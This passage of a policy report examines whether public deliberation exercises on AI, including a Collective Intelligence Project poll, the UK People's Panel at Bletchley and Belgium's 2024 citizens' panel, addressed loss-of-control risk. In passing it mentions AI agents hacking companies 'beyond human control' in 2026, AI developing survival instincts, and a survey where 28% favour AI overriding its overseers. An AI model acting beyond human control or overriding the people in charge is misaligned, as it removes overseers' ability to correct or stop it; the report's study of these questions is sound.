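| 10 | Legality | 5 | A risk |
| 11 | Ethics and behaviour | 18 | A risk |
| 12 | Cognitive impact | 3 | A risk |
| 13 | Wellbeing | 4 | A risk |
| 14 | Accessibility and who is affected | 9 | A risk |
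| 15 | Non-interference | 3 | Managing risk |

Loss of control belongs mainly under "Advanced AI", which the organisers describe as covering agents "taking over" or developing survival instincts. This category ranked third of eleven, behind misuse and unreliable performance and ahead of the category that includes jobs. None of its ten statements was among the five most popular. Unless the organisers filed the nuclear weapons statement here, none was among the five least popular, so all ten scored between 37 and 63. The category's rank is a little sensitive to individual statements, because a 20-point change in one of the ten moves the average by two points.

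The top category, "Oversight", also overlaps with loss of control. It covers both human supervision of AI systems and how far people can control and monitor them.

The Collective Intelligence Project concluded that people care more about good governance than about any specific risk. But the comparison favours governance, because someone who fears fraud and someone who fears an AI takeover can both vote for sufficient regulation, while each may vote against the other's fear. A person might also choose regulation over a statement about AI taking over because they want regulation to prevent a takeover.

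Loss of control did far better here than in most of the surveys that make people choose, but the summary does not show this. None of the four main findings mentions it, and none of the six recommendations is about it. Over-reliance got both a finding and a recommendation, although "Cognitive impact" ranked only twelfth. The organisers had some grounds for this, since the most popular statement named over-reliance and participants later discussed it at length. But in this case the public ranked loss of control fairly high, and the organisers left it out of their main conclusions when they wrote up the results.

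### Did the seeds decide the result?

Participants wrote all five of the most popular statements. The Citizens Foundation's *AI Risk Prioritization*, an account by the organisation behind the voting platform, takes this as proof that the public expanded the experts' agenda instead of merely approving it. The result is unlikely to be luck, because if authorship made no difference, participants' statements would take all five top places only about once in 330 times.

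The statements participants wrote may have ranked highest partly because they were broad. Hardly anyone objects to AI that helps people and doesn't hurt them, and the third-place statement combined several worries. A seed written to match a single evaluation is narrower, so it is easier to pass over. Participants had also read other statements, mostly seeds, before writing their own, so the seeds could have influenced what they thought of adding.

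Even so, the organisers' seed statements do not explain well why loss of control is missing from the main findings. The pool contained ten statements about advanced AI, and participants could add their own, which could outrank the organisers'. In the statements they added, participants mostly asked for understanding, regulation and protection against misuse.

### The roundtable and OpenAI's response

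Six participants later met OpenAI online to discuss the results. The organisers had contacted some of the first people to express interest and spoken to each for 15 to 30 minutes, so the six were keener than the average voter and their views can't be taken to represent anyone else's.

One participant compared chatbots to satellite navigation, which has made people stop memorising routes, and feared that AI would likewise make them stop thinking independently. Another expected AI models to become better than people at every decision. Governments and others would then rely on them, which would "make us lose control over our life". The participant added that this might even be better, "but it also scares me a lot".

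The participant's fear was about losing control over one's own life. In this scenario, the models work well and take over because people keep choosing to use them. This resembles the "passive" loss of control that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* recognises, since a society that has handed over all its decisions might find it hard to take them back. But the participant did not describe a system that resists correction, and the organisers treated the remark as a worry about over-reliance. They recommended testing how often users accept a model's false statements and studying whether people's skills decline.

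OpenAI's response takes up two paragraphs of the report. The company agreed that over-reliance needed to be evaluated more thoroughly and explained more clearly, and pointed out that it had already discussed the problem when it released GPT-4. It had sent the poll to some ChatGPT users and was funding ten teams to experiment with democratic input. It also said it was committed to research and partnerships in line with the recommendations. It set no dates and did not promise to publish the figures the organisers had asked for on how people used its models and how it enforced its usage policies. The response does not mention loss of control, which is unsurprising because the organisers had made no recommendation on it.

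### Control in the organisation's later work

The Collective Intelligence Project now runs regular online sessions with people around the world. According to its *Global Dialogues*, the sessions last 15 to 60 minutes, and partners such as companies, governments and campaign groups can submit questions, including about the risks that concern them most. A group worried about loss of control could therefore try to have the sessions cover it.

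The main results so far are about topics other than losing control of AI. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* covers seven rounds with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries, and reports on trust, emotional support, companionship, children and jobs. The eighth round was about sharing the wealth that AI creates, according to the project's *Built on Shared Knowledge*. Siddarth (2025) warns in *AI + Democracy* of power moving beyond public control, but that worry is about who holds power over AI.

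Two of the Collective Intelligence Project's funders are known for their concern about existential risk. A later edition of *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and the organisation's *Democracy and AI*, a review of 2025, adds the Future of Life Institute. A lack of contact with people who fear catastrophe therefore can't explain the ranking.

Participants do have firm views on human oversight. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* summarises the sixth round, which asked more than a thousand people about AI agents. In high-stakes settings such as handling money, about eight in ten preferred agents that ask permission before acting, even if asking makes them slower. Among people who use AI daily at work, 94% wanted a person to step in when the AI makes a mistake.

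Yet some people would give up a good deal of control if the results were better. In the 2025 dialogues, 28% said that an AI should go against existing rules or the people in charge when its calculations point to a better result. According to the summary of the seven rounds, 37% thought AI could make better decisions for them than their elected representatives, and the figure for the sixth round was 38%. The review of 2025 gives 58%, but that is probably a mistake, because the summary uses the same figure for people who trust chatbots more than their representatives. Nobody asked the 28% whether they would still agree if people could not reverse the AI's decision.

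## The People's Panel on AI at the UK AI Safety Summit (2023)

On 1 and 2 November 2023, the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, mainly about the risks of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. That week a small group of residents, the People's Panel on AI, met in London to follow the summit and write their own recommendations. Unlike participants in the OpenAI exercise, who had voted alone on short statements, panel members had four days to question experts and each other, and they could hardly avoid hearing about catastrophic risk.

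### How the panel came together

Connected by Data, a small British campaign to give communities a say over data and AI, put the panel together in six weeks. The Mozilla Foundation, a non-profit linked to the Firefox browser, was the main funder. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect society, also supported it, as did the Accelerate Programme for Scientific Discovery and the Kavli Centre for Ethics, Science, and the Public. The social researchers Hopkins Van Mil facilitated the discussions.

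The Sortition Foundation sent the panel's invitation to a list of people who had opted in (Davies, *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 1*), whereas most organisers of mini-publics write to randomly chosen people. More than 490 of those invited were interested, and the foundation drew 12 of them at random, with equal numbers of men and women, ages from 22 to 70, and a mix of regions, ethnic backgrounds and familiarity with AI. Eleven took part to the end.

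People who sign up for such a list are probably more interested in public affairs than people who don't. The panel also had only 11 members. In the hypothetical population used earlier, where 2% rank loss of control as their biggest worry, a random panel of 11 has about an 80% chance of including none of them.

The members first met on Zoom, where the organisers asked what was already on their minds. They mentioned healthcare, social media, manipulated information, jobs and the effects of relying on AI. They also wondered how safe AI was and whether it could "get into the wrong hands", which is a worry about misuse rather than loss of control.

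### Four days in London

The panel spent much of its time at the AI Fringe, a programme of public events that coincided with the summit and aimed to widen the discussion beyond frontier safety. The members saw much more of the Fringe than of the summit itself.

On the first day, the panel members heard Nick Clegg of Meta and Madhumita Murgia of the *Financial Times*, and then a session on whether the current conversation about AI safety was needed. Their own discussions started with AI they already knew, such as smart speakers, facial recognition and food delivery apps. Davies (2023), in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 2*, suggests that the rules people want for established technologies can guide the regulation of frontier ones. This is plausible for questions such as who sets the defaults and who profits, but less so for loss of control, because people can still unplug a smart speaker that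 records too much.

On the second day the members tried out chatbots and talked to scientists. When asked who was prime minister, ChatGPT named Boris Johnson, because its knowledge ended in January 2022. Davies (2023) writes in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 3* that such discoveries put the members' fears in context, and quotes a facilitator's summary: "Understanding the limits seems to help us be more hopeful." But an out-of-date chatbot is weak evidence about frontier risk, which mostly concerns systems companies have not yet built. Many chatbots now look up current events, so this limit has largely gone.

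On the third day, the panel watched recordings of the summit's closing plenary, where working groups reported their conclusions, and then asked four experts what governments, companies, universities and civil society should each do about AI. In the evening, according to Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 4* (2023), the members wrote a "postcard from the future" describing 2028 if AI was going well. Their postcards featured cancer research, less hunger, affordable housing and a future that was "not frightening" because people had learned about AI. They drafted their recommendations the next morning. The postcard exercise was a good way to bring out what people value, but it gave them little reason to think about disasters.

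The bulletins name 14 people who spoke to the panel or at sessions it attended. They came from technology companies, the press, Parliament, government, universities, UNESCO and organisations concerned with work, online abuse or digital policy. None represented an organisation that works mainly on loss of control, though one of the unnamed scientists may have. If not, the panel heard about frontier risk from recordings and the news, and could not question anyone who had made a career of studying it.

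### The seven recommendations

The panel presented its recommendations on 3 November. Davies lists them in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*:

1. A global governing body for AI that brings together citizens, impartial experts and governments, including those of the global south.
2. A British system of governance that puts citizens at the heart of decisions, with evidence from scientists, ethicists, companies and others.
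3. Efforts to raise awareness of AI at home, at school and at work, covering risks such as addiction to social media as well as opportunities.
4. A safe transition for workers, with training that employers might help to fund through a dedicated tax.
5. A continued national conversation on AI, in which the People's Panel would go on meeting.
6. Inclusive collaboration on a vision of life in which AI serves human needs.
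7. Transparency at all times, for example through a "black box flight recorder" for AI models that protects trade secrets but that companies would share when things go wrong.

The second and fifth recommendations, and part of the first, are about public involvement. This is partly because the organisers asked the members to imagine how people might take part in decisions about AI, and a group asked to imagine a role for the public will usually recommend one. This was one of four tasks that Tennison and Davies describe in *Let's give people power over AI*. The others were summarising what the members had learned, judging it against their hopes and expectations, and making recommendations.

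The members also discussed red lines for AI. Those that Davies (2023) reports in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 6* concern inequality, discriminatory profiling, the abuse of personal data, and the replacement of people where human contact is best or the role is critical, as with judges and jurors. A ban on AI judges protects human oversight, but none of these red lines concerns AI that people cannot correct or stop.

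### What the panel did with frontier risk

Before presenting, the members reviewed how well the summit and the Fringe had represented the public's concerns. They were glad that the Bletchley Declaration, the summit's statement, acknowledged the importance of AI safety, and they welcomed comparisons with nuclear and airline safety. They wanted to hear more about "practical safety systems to address AI as a possible weapon of mass destruction", and about climate change, the power of technologists, the harm AI already does (particularly through social media) and the role of citizens.

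The panel members did not ignore catastrophic risk. After a week of sessions on jobs, democracy and public voice, they still thought they had heard too little about preventing mass destruction. They asked for more on present harms too, so they did not treat the two as competing concerns. The survey experiments on extinction headlines also suggest that people can worry about both.

The evidence on loss of control is weaker. A weapon needs someone to use it, so the panel's request fits the earlier worry about AI falling into the wrong hands. The comparison with reactors and aircraft is closer to this risk, because both can run out of control even when everyone involved wants them to work. But the members may simply have liked the idea of strict inspection, and the comparison takes up only one line of the bulletin.

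Neither concern became a recommendation. The panel kept the airline comparison in its proposal for a flight recorder, which shows how a catastrophic worry can turn into an ordinary measure during drafting. Flight recorders have made flying safer because investigators recover them after a crash and engineers then change the next aircraft. Recorders for AI could help people learn from the small failures that Stix and colleagues call deviation, but they would be of little use after an irreversible loss of control. A global governing body might help prevent such a loss, depending on its powers, but the panel proposed one to promote cooperation that includes the global south.

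In the report that the AI Fringe published afterwards, the industry contributors called existential risks important but said they "fall outside the general public's sphere of influence". They wanted the government to prioritise public concerns about present-day AI while also making provisions for existential risk. This view gives organisers a reason to leave the subject out. But individuals also have little influence over climate change or employment law, and public consultations exist partly to give them some.

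### The letter to the prime minister

The day before the panel first met in London, more than 100 organisations and individuals criticised the summit in an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. Connected by Data, which organised the panel, coordinated the letter with the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions, and the Open Rights Group, which campaigns on privacy and free expression online. Mozilla, the panel's main funder, signed it. Both the organiser and the main funder had therefore publicly criticised the summit before the panel assessed it.

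*AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) quotes the letter at length. Its signatories called the summit a closed-door event, "overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of systems built by the companies that wanted to shape the rules. They pointed to people fired or refused a loan by an algorithm, to biometric surveillance and discredited predictive policing, and to small businesses and artists squeezed out by large technology companies.

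The letter objects to who attended the summit and to what they discussed. These complaints are separate, since a government could invite unions and residents to a summit on loss of control, or fill a summit on hiring algorithms with technology executives. The first complaint is strong whatever one thinks of the second. The signatories wrote that tackling present harms would lay the foundations for managing future ones, and they did not dismiss catastrophic risk as science fiction.

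Sunak had already defended the agenda in a speech on 26 October. According to Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’*, he said people did not need to lose sleep over existential risk, but that the consequences would be incredibly serious if it materialised.

In May 2023, more than 100 AI professors, along with other scholars and company executives, signed a one-sentence statement that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. People worried about loss of control had an answer to the objection that the statement distracted from present harms. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, written that August, two volunteers who had worked on the statement argue that present harms and extinction risk have common causes (Brauner and Chan, 2023).

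One cause is that nobody knows how to design AI systems that reliably do what their makers intend. Brauner and Chan's example is a system meant to allocate health care by need. It used past spending to estimate need, and because less had been spent on Black patients, it discriminated against them. Another cause is competition without much accountability, which encourages organisations to deploy systems before checking them properly. They argue that with more capable systems, the same causes could lead to human marginalisation or extinction. Their remedies include democratic oversight of computing power and data, independent audits, human oversight of critical decisions, and more money for research on safety and social effects.

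The argument works well for audits and accountability but less well for the health system, because its managers could replace the faulty measure once they noticed the problem. Loss of control begins when people can no longer make such corrections, and a panel could discuss biased estimates for a week without raising that possibility. Brauner and Chan concede that work on present harms sometimes differs from work on extinction.

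Brauner and Chan disagree with the letter's signatories mostly about timing. If governments have decades, they can start with present harms and build up the laws and institutions they will need later. Brauner and Chan think even 20 years is short for creating global governance, and cite the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's expectation that AI could broadly surpass human cognitive abilities within five to 20 years. They would work on present and future risks at the same time. The AI break-ins of summer 2026 came less than three years after the letter. Nobody died and people regained control, but it is now harder to call the risk "remote".

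### Who runs participation and who works on loss of control

Public participation in AI and work on loss of control have developed in different groups of organisations, which have different strategies.

| Field | Examples | Usual strategy | Main interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data rights | Connected by Data, Ada Lovelace Institute | Research, training, public discussion of particular uses of AI | Participation and present harms |
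| Digital rights | Open Rights Group, Privacy International | Public campaigns, legal action | Participation and present harms |
| Labour | TUC and its member unions | Bargaining over AI at work | Participation and present harms |
| Democracy | Sortition Foundation, Iswe Foundation | Running and promoting assemblies | Participation |
| Technical safety | Apollo Research | Studying and testing dangerous behaviour | Loss of control |
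| Policy and lobbying | Future of Life Institute | Open letters, proposals to governments | Loss of control |
| Protest | PauseAI, Stop the AI Race | Marches for a pause in development | Loss of control |

They also have different funders. In *Why we're winding up in 2027*, Tennison (2026) names the Shuttleworth Foundation, Omidyar Network, Luminate, JRRT and the Mohn Westlake Foundation as funders of Connected by Data. None of them is known mainly for concern about extinction. The main philanthropic funders of work on catastrophic risk include Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

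Tennison founded Connected by Data, whose turnover was only around £400,000. She acknowledges that organisations like hers need money to survive, so they may take on projects that funders believe in more than they do, and they "all swarm into the same areas" because those are the ones with funding. She does not mention loss of control, but if no funder of public participation asks for that topic, a small organisation would have to give up something else to cover it. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) likewise treats financial interests as one cause, but not the only one, of the divide between AI ethics, which focuses on immediate effects, and AI safety.

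Research on AI safety and AI ethics is similarly divided. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analyses the network behind more than 6,000 papers and finds that researchers connect mostly within their own field and that links between the two fields are fragile. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compares the content of 3,555 papers and finds considerable overlap, particularly on transparency and inadequate governance. Even with these shared concerns, the weak links mean that an organiser from one field who needs a speaker at six weeks' notice will probably ask someone in the same field.

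Their strategies can also conflict. Groups that warn of catastrophe want people to see that future AI could be unlike anything they know. Tennison and Davies think that stressing how new, complex or "frontier" a technology is makes people feel unable to judge it, and leaves the decisions to its makers. Fear was the panel's predominant emotion at the start, and they count it as a success that panel members came to see AI as "less magical, and more of a tool" they could wield. They conclude that narratives about AI should be hopeful rather than fearful. Frightened people may well defer to experts, but a process designed to make people see AI as a tool they can wield, rather than as something nobody can stop, is unlikely to end with proposals about loss of control.

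Proposals from the safety side often give residents little role. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for example, calls for limits on computing power and research early enough to keep anyone from training dangerous systems. The plan depends on persuading powerful governments. Its supporters could ask a citizens' assembly whether people would accept the drawbacks, but they don't need one to write the treaty.

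The organisers' influence is therefore a good explanation for whom the panel met and how it spent its time. City AM's *Obsessing about the existential risk of god-like AI misses the point* even counts people's panels among the events that sprang up in response to talk of extinction. But the organisers did not suppress the subject. They showed the panel the summit's conclusions. They also published the panel's request to hear more about weapons of mass destruction, days after signing a letter in which they complained of too much speculation.

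### Alliances and protests by 2026

The two sides have since begun to march together. On 28 February 2026 PauseAI, which has called for a pause in frontier AI development since 2023, joined a new group, Pull the Plug, for a protest past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* puts the crowd at about 300 at its peak, while *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026), by Extinction Rebellion UK, a climate group that took part, puts it at "thousands". The lower figure is more credible because *One Year of PauseAI UK* also gives around 300, and organisers seldom underestimate the size of their own marches.

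Pull the Plug wants citizens' assemblies whose decisions bind the government. Its founders were Harry Atkinson, who had worked in film, and Frieda Lurken, who had co-founded Extinction Rebellion. Lurken told Transformer that there were good points on both sides and that nobody had to play them off against each other. According to MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026), the coalition asked for binding assemblies and a global pause on frontier research. *One Year of PauseAI UK* says the march succeeded in bringing together "historically opposed" interests.

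The organisers ended the day with an assembly of their own, where protesters discussed their fears in small groups. Protesters are a very different sample from people chosen by lot, but Transformer's reporter still heard mostly about data centres, water, creativity and the theft of artists' work, even though PauseAI's leaders spoke from the platform about existential risk. One participant with a degree in computational intelligence feared extinction.

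Connected by Data, which organised the 2023 panel, also helped Pull the Plug, a group that now campaigns alongside PauseAI. In Connected by Data's *Annual Report 2025–26*, Lurken thanks the organisation for introducing Pull the Plug to many other groups and for advice on running deliberations.

In August 2026, after the first reports of AI agents hacking companies, WeMove Europe, a general campaign group, took up both agendas. Its petition *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026) calls for stronger data protection and for a temporary pause on dangerous AI systems until their makers prove to independent evaluators that the systems are safe. The petition is written for people with no special interest in AI, yet it describes the agents as "operating beyond human control", which is almost what this report means by loss of control.

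Other campaigners prefer a narrow demand. In July, marchers in San Francisco called on the head of every major AI company to commit publicly to a pause if all the others credibly did the same. Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, writes that he joined because the demand was precise and would not have joined a march against AI in general. A broad coalition that attracts picture-book illustrators may therefore lose people like him.

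The British alliance may also be loose. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reports that PauseAI drew around 1,000 people to a rally on 21 November for a moratorium on advanced AI. Two weeks later, Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion led hundreds on a separate march through London. Pull the Plug's invitation, *Let People Control AI*, listed misinformation, surveillance, data centres, copyright and environmental damage, but did not mention AI escaping human control. The two groups were again attracting people with different messages, though separate marches do not prove a quarrel. Pull the Plug also planned a gathering after its march to discuss the results of what it called the UK's first major citizens' assembly on AI.

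Some safety organisations now support public deliberation. PauseAI has marched for binding assemblies, and the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund have funded work by the Collective Intelligence Project. But safety organisations are still largely absent from the most ambitious plan, the Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to build public deliberation into global AI governance. Its supporters launched it in Geneva in July 2026, alongside the first United Nations dialogue on AI governance. Connected by Data (2026) lists 12 co-organisers of the launch, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Iswe Foundation and Women at the Table, and none specialises in loss of control.

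The campaign does not exclude loss of control. In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, Davies warns that AI could be misaligned with the public interest, human rights, sustainable development and safety, and asks funders to invest in community assemblies and the institutions that would connect them to global talks. Foundations worried about loss of control could fund this work, but they may need to find new partners because Connected by Data, the campaign's interim secretariat, plans to close in 2027.

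## Belgium's citizens' panel on AI (2024)

The 11 members of the People's Panel in London were responding to an international summit on frontier risk. A few months later, Belgium gave 60 people six days to discuss AI in general. From January to June 2024 Belgium had the rotating presidency of the EU Council, where national ministers negotiate EU laws, and its foreign ministry hoped the panel would inspire the EU's priorities for the next five years. Two researchers from Brussels universities attended all three weekends and published a critical study, so the organisers' account is not the only one.

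### Sixty people and nine messages

The ministry hired two consultancies, Glassroots and Missions Publiques, and a communications agency, VO Citizen, to run the panel. They sent letters to 16,200 randomly selected people. In *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), the Belgian presidency reports that 1,170 accepted (about 7%) and that the organisers drew 60 of them by lot, adjusting for language, region, age, sex, origin and socioeconomic position. They paid each member 320 euros and arranged child care, and only three dropped out. If 2% of the population rank loss of control as their biggest worry, as in the earlier hypothetical, a random panel of 60 has about a 70% chance of including at least one of them.

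The organisers asked the panel how it saw the "further evolution and development" of AI in Europe, what risks and opportunities AI brings to society, and what European political and private players should focus on over the next five years. They wanted a "vision" of what was and wasn't desirable, and did not ask for recommendations, because they thought technical proposals would soon be out of date.

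In February the members watched demonstrations, put questions to experts and chose themes. In March they discussed the themes in small groups and questioned the state secretary for digitalisation. In April experts commented on their drafts, and the members approved nine key messages almost unanimously:

1. AI should help people at work without replacing them.
2. Schools and public campaigns should teach people of all ages to use AI critically.
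3. The EU should rethink its economic system and resist monopolies in AI.
4. Europe should invest in AI for research and keep its researchers.
5. Policy should take account of AI's use of energy, water and materials.
6. The law should treat deepfakes as a high risk.
7. The EU should invest more in AI and defend its values.
8. The EU should take the lead in seeking global agreements on AI.
9. Humans should stay "in the loop", and people should keep human contact.

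By then the EU's AI Act was no longer open to change. Negotiators had agreed on it in December 2023, and the European Parliament adopted it in March, between the panel's first and second weekends. The Brussels Times article *'We all want a similar outcome'* reported that the panel would have no concrete impact on legislation.

### What the panel wrote about control

The ninth message is about human oversight. Members wanted someone involved throughout the decision process, not just to approve the result at the end. That person should be able to explain or intervene, particularly in high-risk matters such as a diagnosis or a loan.

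The panel had time to examine only two fields, medicine and defence. In medicine, members thought AI should not prescribe drugs by itself and that a human should make the final decision, because people can answer for their mistakes. Some added that AI might make diagnoses more objective. In defence, they wanted ultimate responsibility to stay with humans, but they could accept a decision by a machine if people had taken part in the input phase and checked the data it used. The foreign ministry, FPS Foreign Affairs, gives a stricter version on its website, in which a human must always take part in the decision, especially a decision to bomb a target. The members' own text would allow a person to check the data beforehand and be absent when the machine chooses.

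In the panel's report, "losing control" refers to Europe's dependence on foreign products. Members feared that Europeans would have little say over which AI products companies develop and would have fewer safe ones to choose from.

Other passages come closer to loss of control. Members wanted people in every profession to keep enough basic knowledge to take over if an AI system failed, for instance during a cyberattack or a power cut. This would be a sensible precaution against "passive" loss of control through dependence on AI. They also wanted the EU to be able to force companies to take AI systems off the European market after misuse or a breach of the rules, which would work only while the company could still switch the system off.

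The report opens with a poem by a member called Jonny, who compares AI to TNT and the splitting of the atom and writes that "the genie is out of the bottle". The poem is about a technology that people cannot uninvent, not a system they cannot stop, and it ends with a call for humans to make the right choices. The members also mentioned nuclear weapons and landmines when they called for global agreements on AI. But they wanted those agreements to cover ethics (including the use of AI in war), climate impact and social justice, and worried that agreements might slow AI development in Europe.

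The panel's report does not describe loss of control itself. In the discussion of deepfakes, members wrote that the people who make and use AI systems are responsible for what happens, not the systems. That is reasonable for deepfakes, and the rest of the report describes AI in much the same way, as a tool that does harm because of its owners or users.

The form of the output does not explain this gap, because members didn't have to propose measures that a government could carry out. They admitted that they had not fully developed their message on the economy, but they included it because they thought the subject was serious, and they asked for a separate panel on it. They could have done the same with loss of control.

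### How the organisers framed AI

Petit and Oleart (2026), in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, argue that the organisers shaped the result through a series of choices, beginning with the questions. Asking about the "further evolution and development" of AI assumes that AI will keep developing, so a member who thought companies should stop building more powerful systems had no question that invited that answer. The organisers also stressed that Europe was "lagging behind" the United States and China, which made slow development sound like a problem. However, the second question asked about risks without restricting which ones, so members could still name loss of control as a danger.

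On the first afternoon, the organisers showed members 15 applications of AI, in fields such as medicine, transport, defence, employment and the media, to give everyone a similar understanding of what AI means in practice. Petit and Oleart think these demonstrations probably influenced the members' idea of AI more than any expert explanation did. A demonstration normally shows a product doing the job its maker intended, with somebody there to run it. Someone who watches it may leave worried about jobs or personal data, but will have seen no reason to think that people could lose the ability to stop such a system.

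The organisers also "deliberately excluded" how AI works, on the grounds that citizens' expertise is social and human. They provided no briefing material at the start, whereas DemocracyNext recommends an information kit of at least 50 pages. A panel can discuss jobs or deepfakes well without knowing how a model is built, but loss of control is harder because the case for taking it seriously is partly technical. Developers train a model instead of writing out its behaviour line by line, so they cannot be sure what it has learned or how it will act in a new situation. Someone who doesn't know this may dismiss loss of control as science fiction.

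The organisers did not exclude the subject completely, as experts answered the question "What is AI?" on the first Sunday and gave a general introduction in March. But the members evidently thought it mattered, since their second message calls on people to understand where an AI system's data comes from and how developers train it, topics the organisers had left out of the panel's programme.

On the first Sunday afternoon, members chose their themes: climate, health, the EU's position in the world, European autonomy, democracy and the media, work, education, and defence and security. Petit and Oleart mention five fields from the demonstrations, and all but transport became themes. This is weak evidence that the demonstrations influenced the choice, because most groups asked about AI would probably think of health and work anyway.

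In March, small groups discussed the themes separately, which Petit and Oleart say encouraged members to think in silos. They do not mention that members also looked at the themes from six angles they chose themselves, such as ethics, privacy and well-being. But control of AI was not among these, and a danger that could come from any sufficiently capable system does not obviously belong in a group on schools or hospitals. It was more likely to come up under the security theme, where the panel wrote mostly about cyberattacks and unfriendly countries.

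The organisers say that the citizens decided the panel's direction. They began with what members "thought or felt" about AI because they believed a formal presentation would have imposed a framework. *How Belgium is Giving Citizens a Say on AI* (Wetherall-Grujić, 2024) likewise reports that the organisers left the scope open so that participants could raise whatever they found important.

This is compatible with most of what Petit and Oleart describe. Members did choose the themes, and neither account suggests that the organisers rejected any. But members had to choose within two days, after an afternoon of demonstrations and a morning with experts the organisers had invited. Leaving out the formal presentation gave more weight to whatever members saw first. The organisers' report is good evidence of the timetable, the questions and the text members approved. It can't show that the choice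 was free of influence, because the organisers are describing their own work and had no other panel to compare it with.

### Who spoke to the panel

More than 40 experts took part. Petit and Oleart found that most came from research and academia, consulting and business. The panel's report thanks 35 speakers and advisers by name, including professors, hospital staff, officials, people from the public employment service, and employees of technology firms. Microsoft appears twice in that list and had one of the seven seats on the committee that oversaw the process. The organisers also used Microsoft software to experiment with summarising the discussions.

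Petit and Oleart also report that members received a list of books, films and television series that included *Tools and Weapons*, by Microsoft's president, and *The Coming Wave*, by the head of Microsoft's AI division. The list also included the films *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Blade Runner 2049* and the series *Black Mirror*. They suggest that mixing executives' books with science fiction may have made AI seem more abstract and less tied to technical reality.

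The list did include works that deal with loss of control. In *2001*, a spaceship's computer kills members of the crew and refuses to let the survivor back on board, and *The Coming Wave* discusses at length whether people can contain powerful technologies. Nobody has reported how many members read or watched anything on the list. Those who did would have encountered the idea mainly as fiction, and the programme does not seem to have included anyone whose job was to explain which parts of it engineers take seriously.

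The speakers' role may have helped keep the subject out. According to Missions Publiques' *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, the consultancy coordinated and briefed them. The organisers then had them respond to points that members raised, so that citizens would set the direction. This gives speakers little reason to introduce new topics, so a danger that members haven't heard of can go unmentioned without anyone deciding to exclude it. The experts who commented on the drafts in April could have pointed out the omission, but none of the published accounts suggests that they did.

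Petit and Oleart were concerned about other omissions, including the absence of trade unions, advocacy groups, and critical experts on data rights, labour and digital justice, several of whom were arguing at the time that the AI Act did too little for human rights. They also noted that the panel never discussed the badly treated workers, mostly in the Global South, whose labour AI depends on. A presidency text republished by IEU Monitoring (2024) mentions speakers from civil society, but the organisers' description of their method lists only academia, business and government, and none of the 35 names appears with a union or campaign group affiliation.

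Petit and Oleart's list of missing voices does not include safety researchers. Judging by affiliation, none of the 35 came from an organisation that works mainly on loss of control, though some of the academics may have known the subject. If the organisers had invited everyone on Petit and Oleart's list, the panel might have written much more about surveillance and workers' rights but still nothing about AI that people cannot stop. The British groups that run public participation are similarly distant from those that warn of catastrophe.

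### What the observers saw

Petit and Oleart attended every session, took field notes, spoke with organisers and members, and compared impressions with other observers. They could follow only the French-speaking working groups, but they say the Dutch-speaking groups made similar proposals. They also started from the theory that such panels tend to serve the institutions that run them. Their study is therefore strong evidence of what people said and did in front of them, but weaker evidence of why people said and did those things.

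Petit and Oleart describe one interruption. After a talk on AI and defence, a member remarked that speakers kept referring to the war in Ukraine but not to Israel's actions against the Palestinians, despite Israel's documented use of AI in warfare. A moderator cut in before the member had finished and called on somebody else. The expert later briefly acknowledged Israel's use of AI. Petit and Oleart see this as a case of facilitators deciding which examples people could discuss. The moderator may only have wanted to avoid an argument or save time, and this was one moment in six days. But it shows how easily a topic can be dropped before anyone writes it down, leaving readers of the final report unaware that a member raised it.

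Their most serious finding is that the organisers changed the choice of speakers for the last weekend to "re-balance" the members' negative view of AI, concerned that they had been very critical in the early sessions. Yet the first speakers had mostly been positive, with a few exceptions such as those on deepfakes, and according to Petit and Oleart no expert had directly attacked AI. Organisers of a mini-public are supposed to balance speakers against one another, and choosing speakers to offset the members' opinions treats those opinions as a mistake to correct.

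The organisers' report does not mention this change, and Petit and Oleart do not name the speakers who came or went, so it is hard to know how much difference it made. There is also no published record of what the early criticism was about. While the panel was still meeting, one of the organisers, Inès da Câmara Santa Clara Gomes, told Democracy Technologies that "a lot of people expressed their fears relating to AI" and that listening to these fears was important. Some people may have feared losing control of AI, but if so, those fears had disappeared by April.

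### The charge of citizenwashing

Petit and Oleart accuse the organisers of citizenwashing, a term modelled on "greenwashing". It means that an authority creates the illusion of acting for a representative group of people whose views it does not intend to take seriously. They argue that the Belgian panel and an earlier one steered members towards conclusions in line with EU policies that big technology companies had already shaped, and so built support for those policies.

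The European Commission held the earlier panel, on virtual worlds such as the "metaverse", in 2023, with Missions Publiques among its contractors. It asked 150 people what should guide the development of "desirable and fair" virtual worlds, not whether to develop them. Its organisers played a promotional video from the carmaker Renault without offering a critical view. Only one of the 23 recommendations mentioned penalties for companies, and only one mentioned binding legislation. The similarities between the two panels make it less likely that the Belgian choices were accidental.

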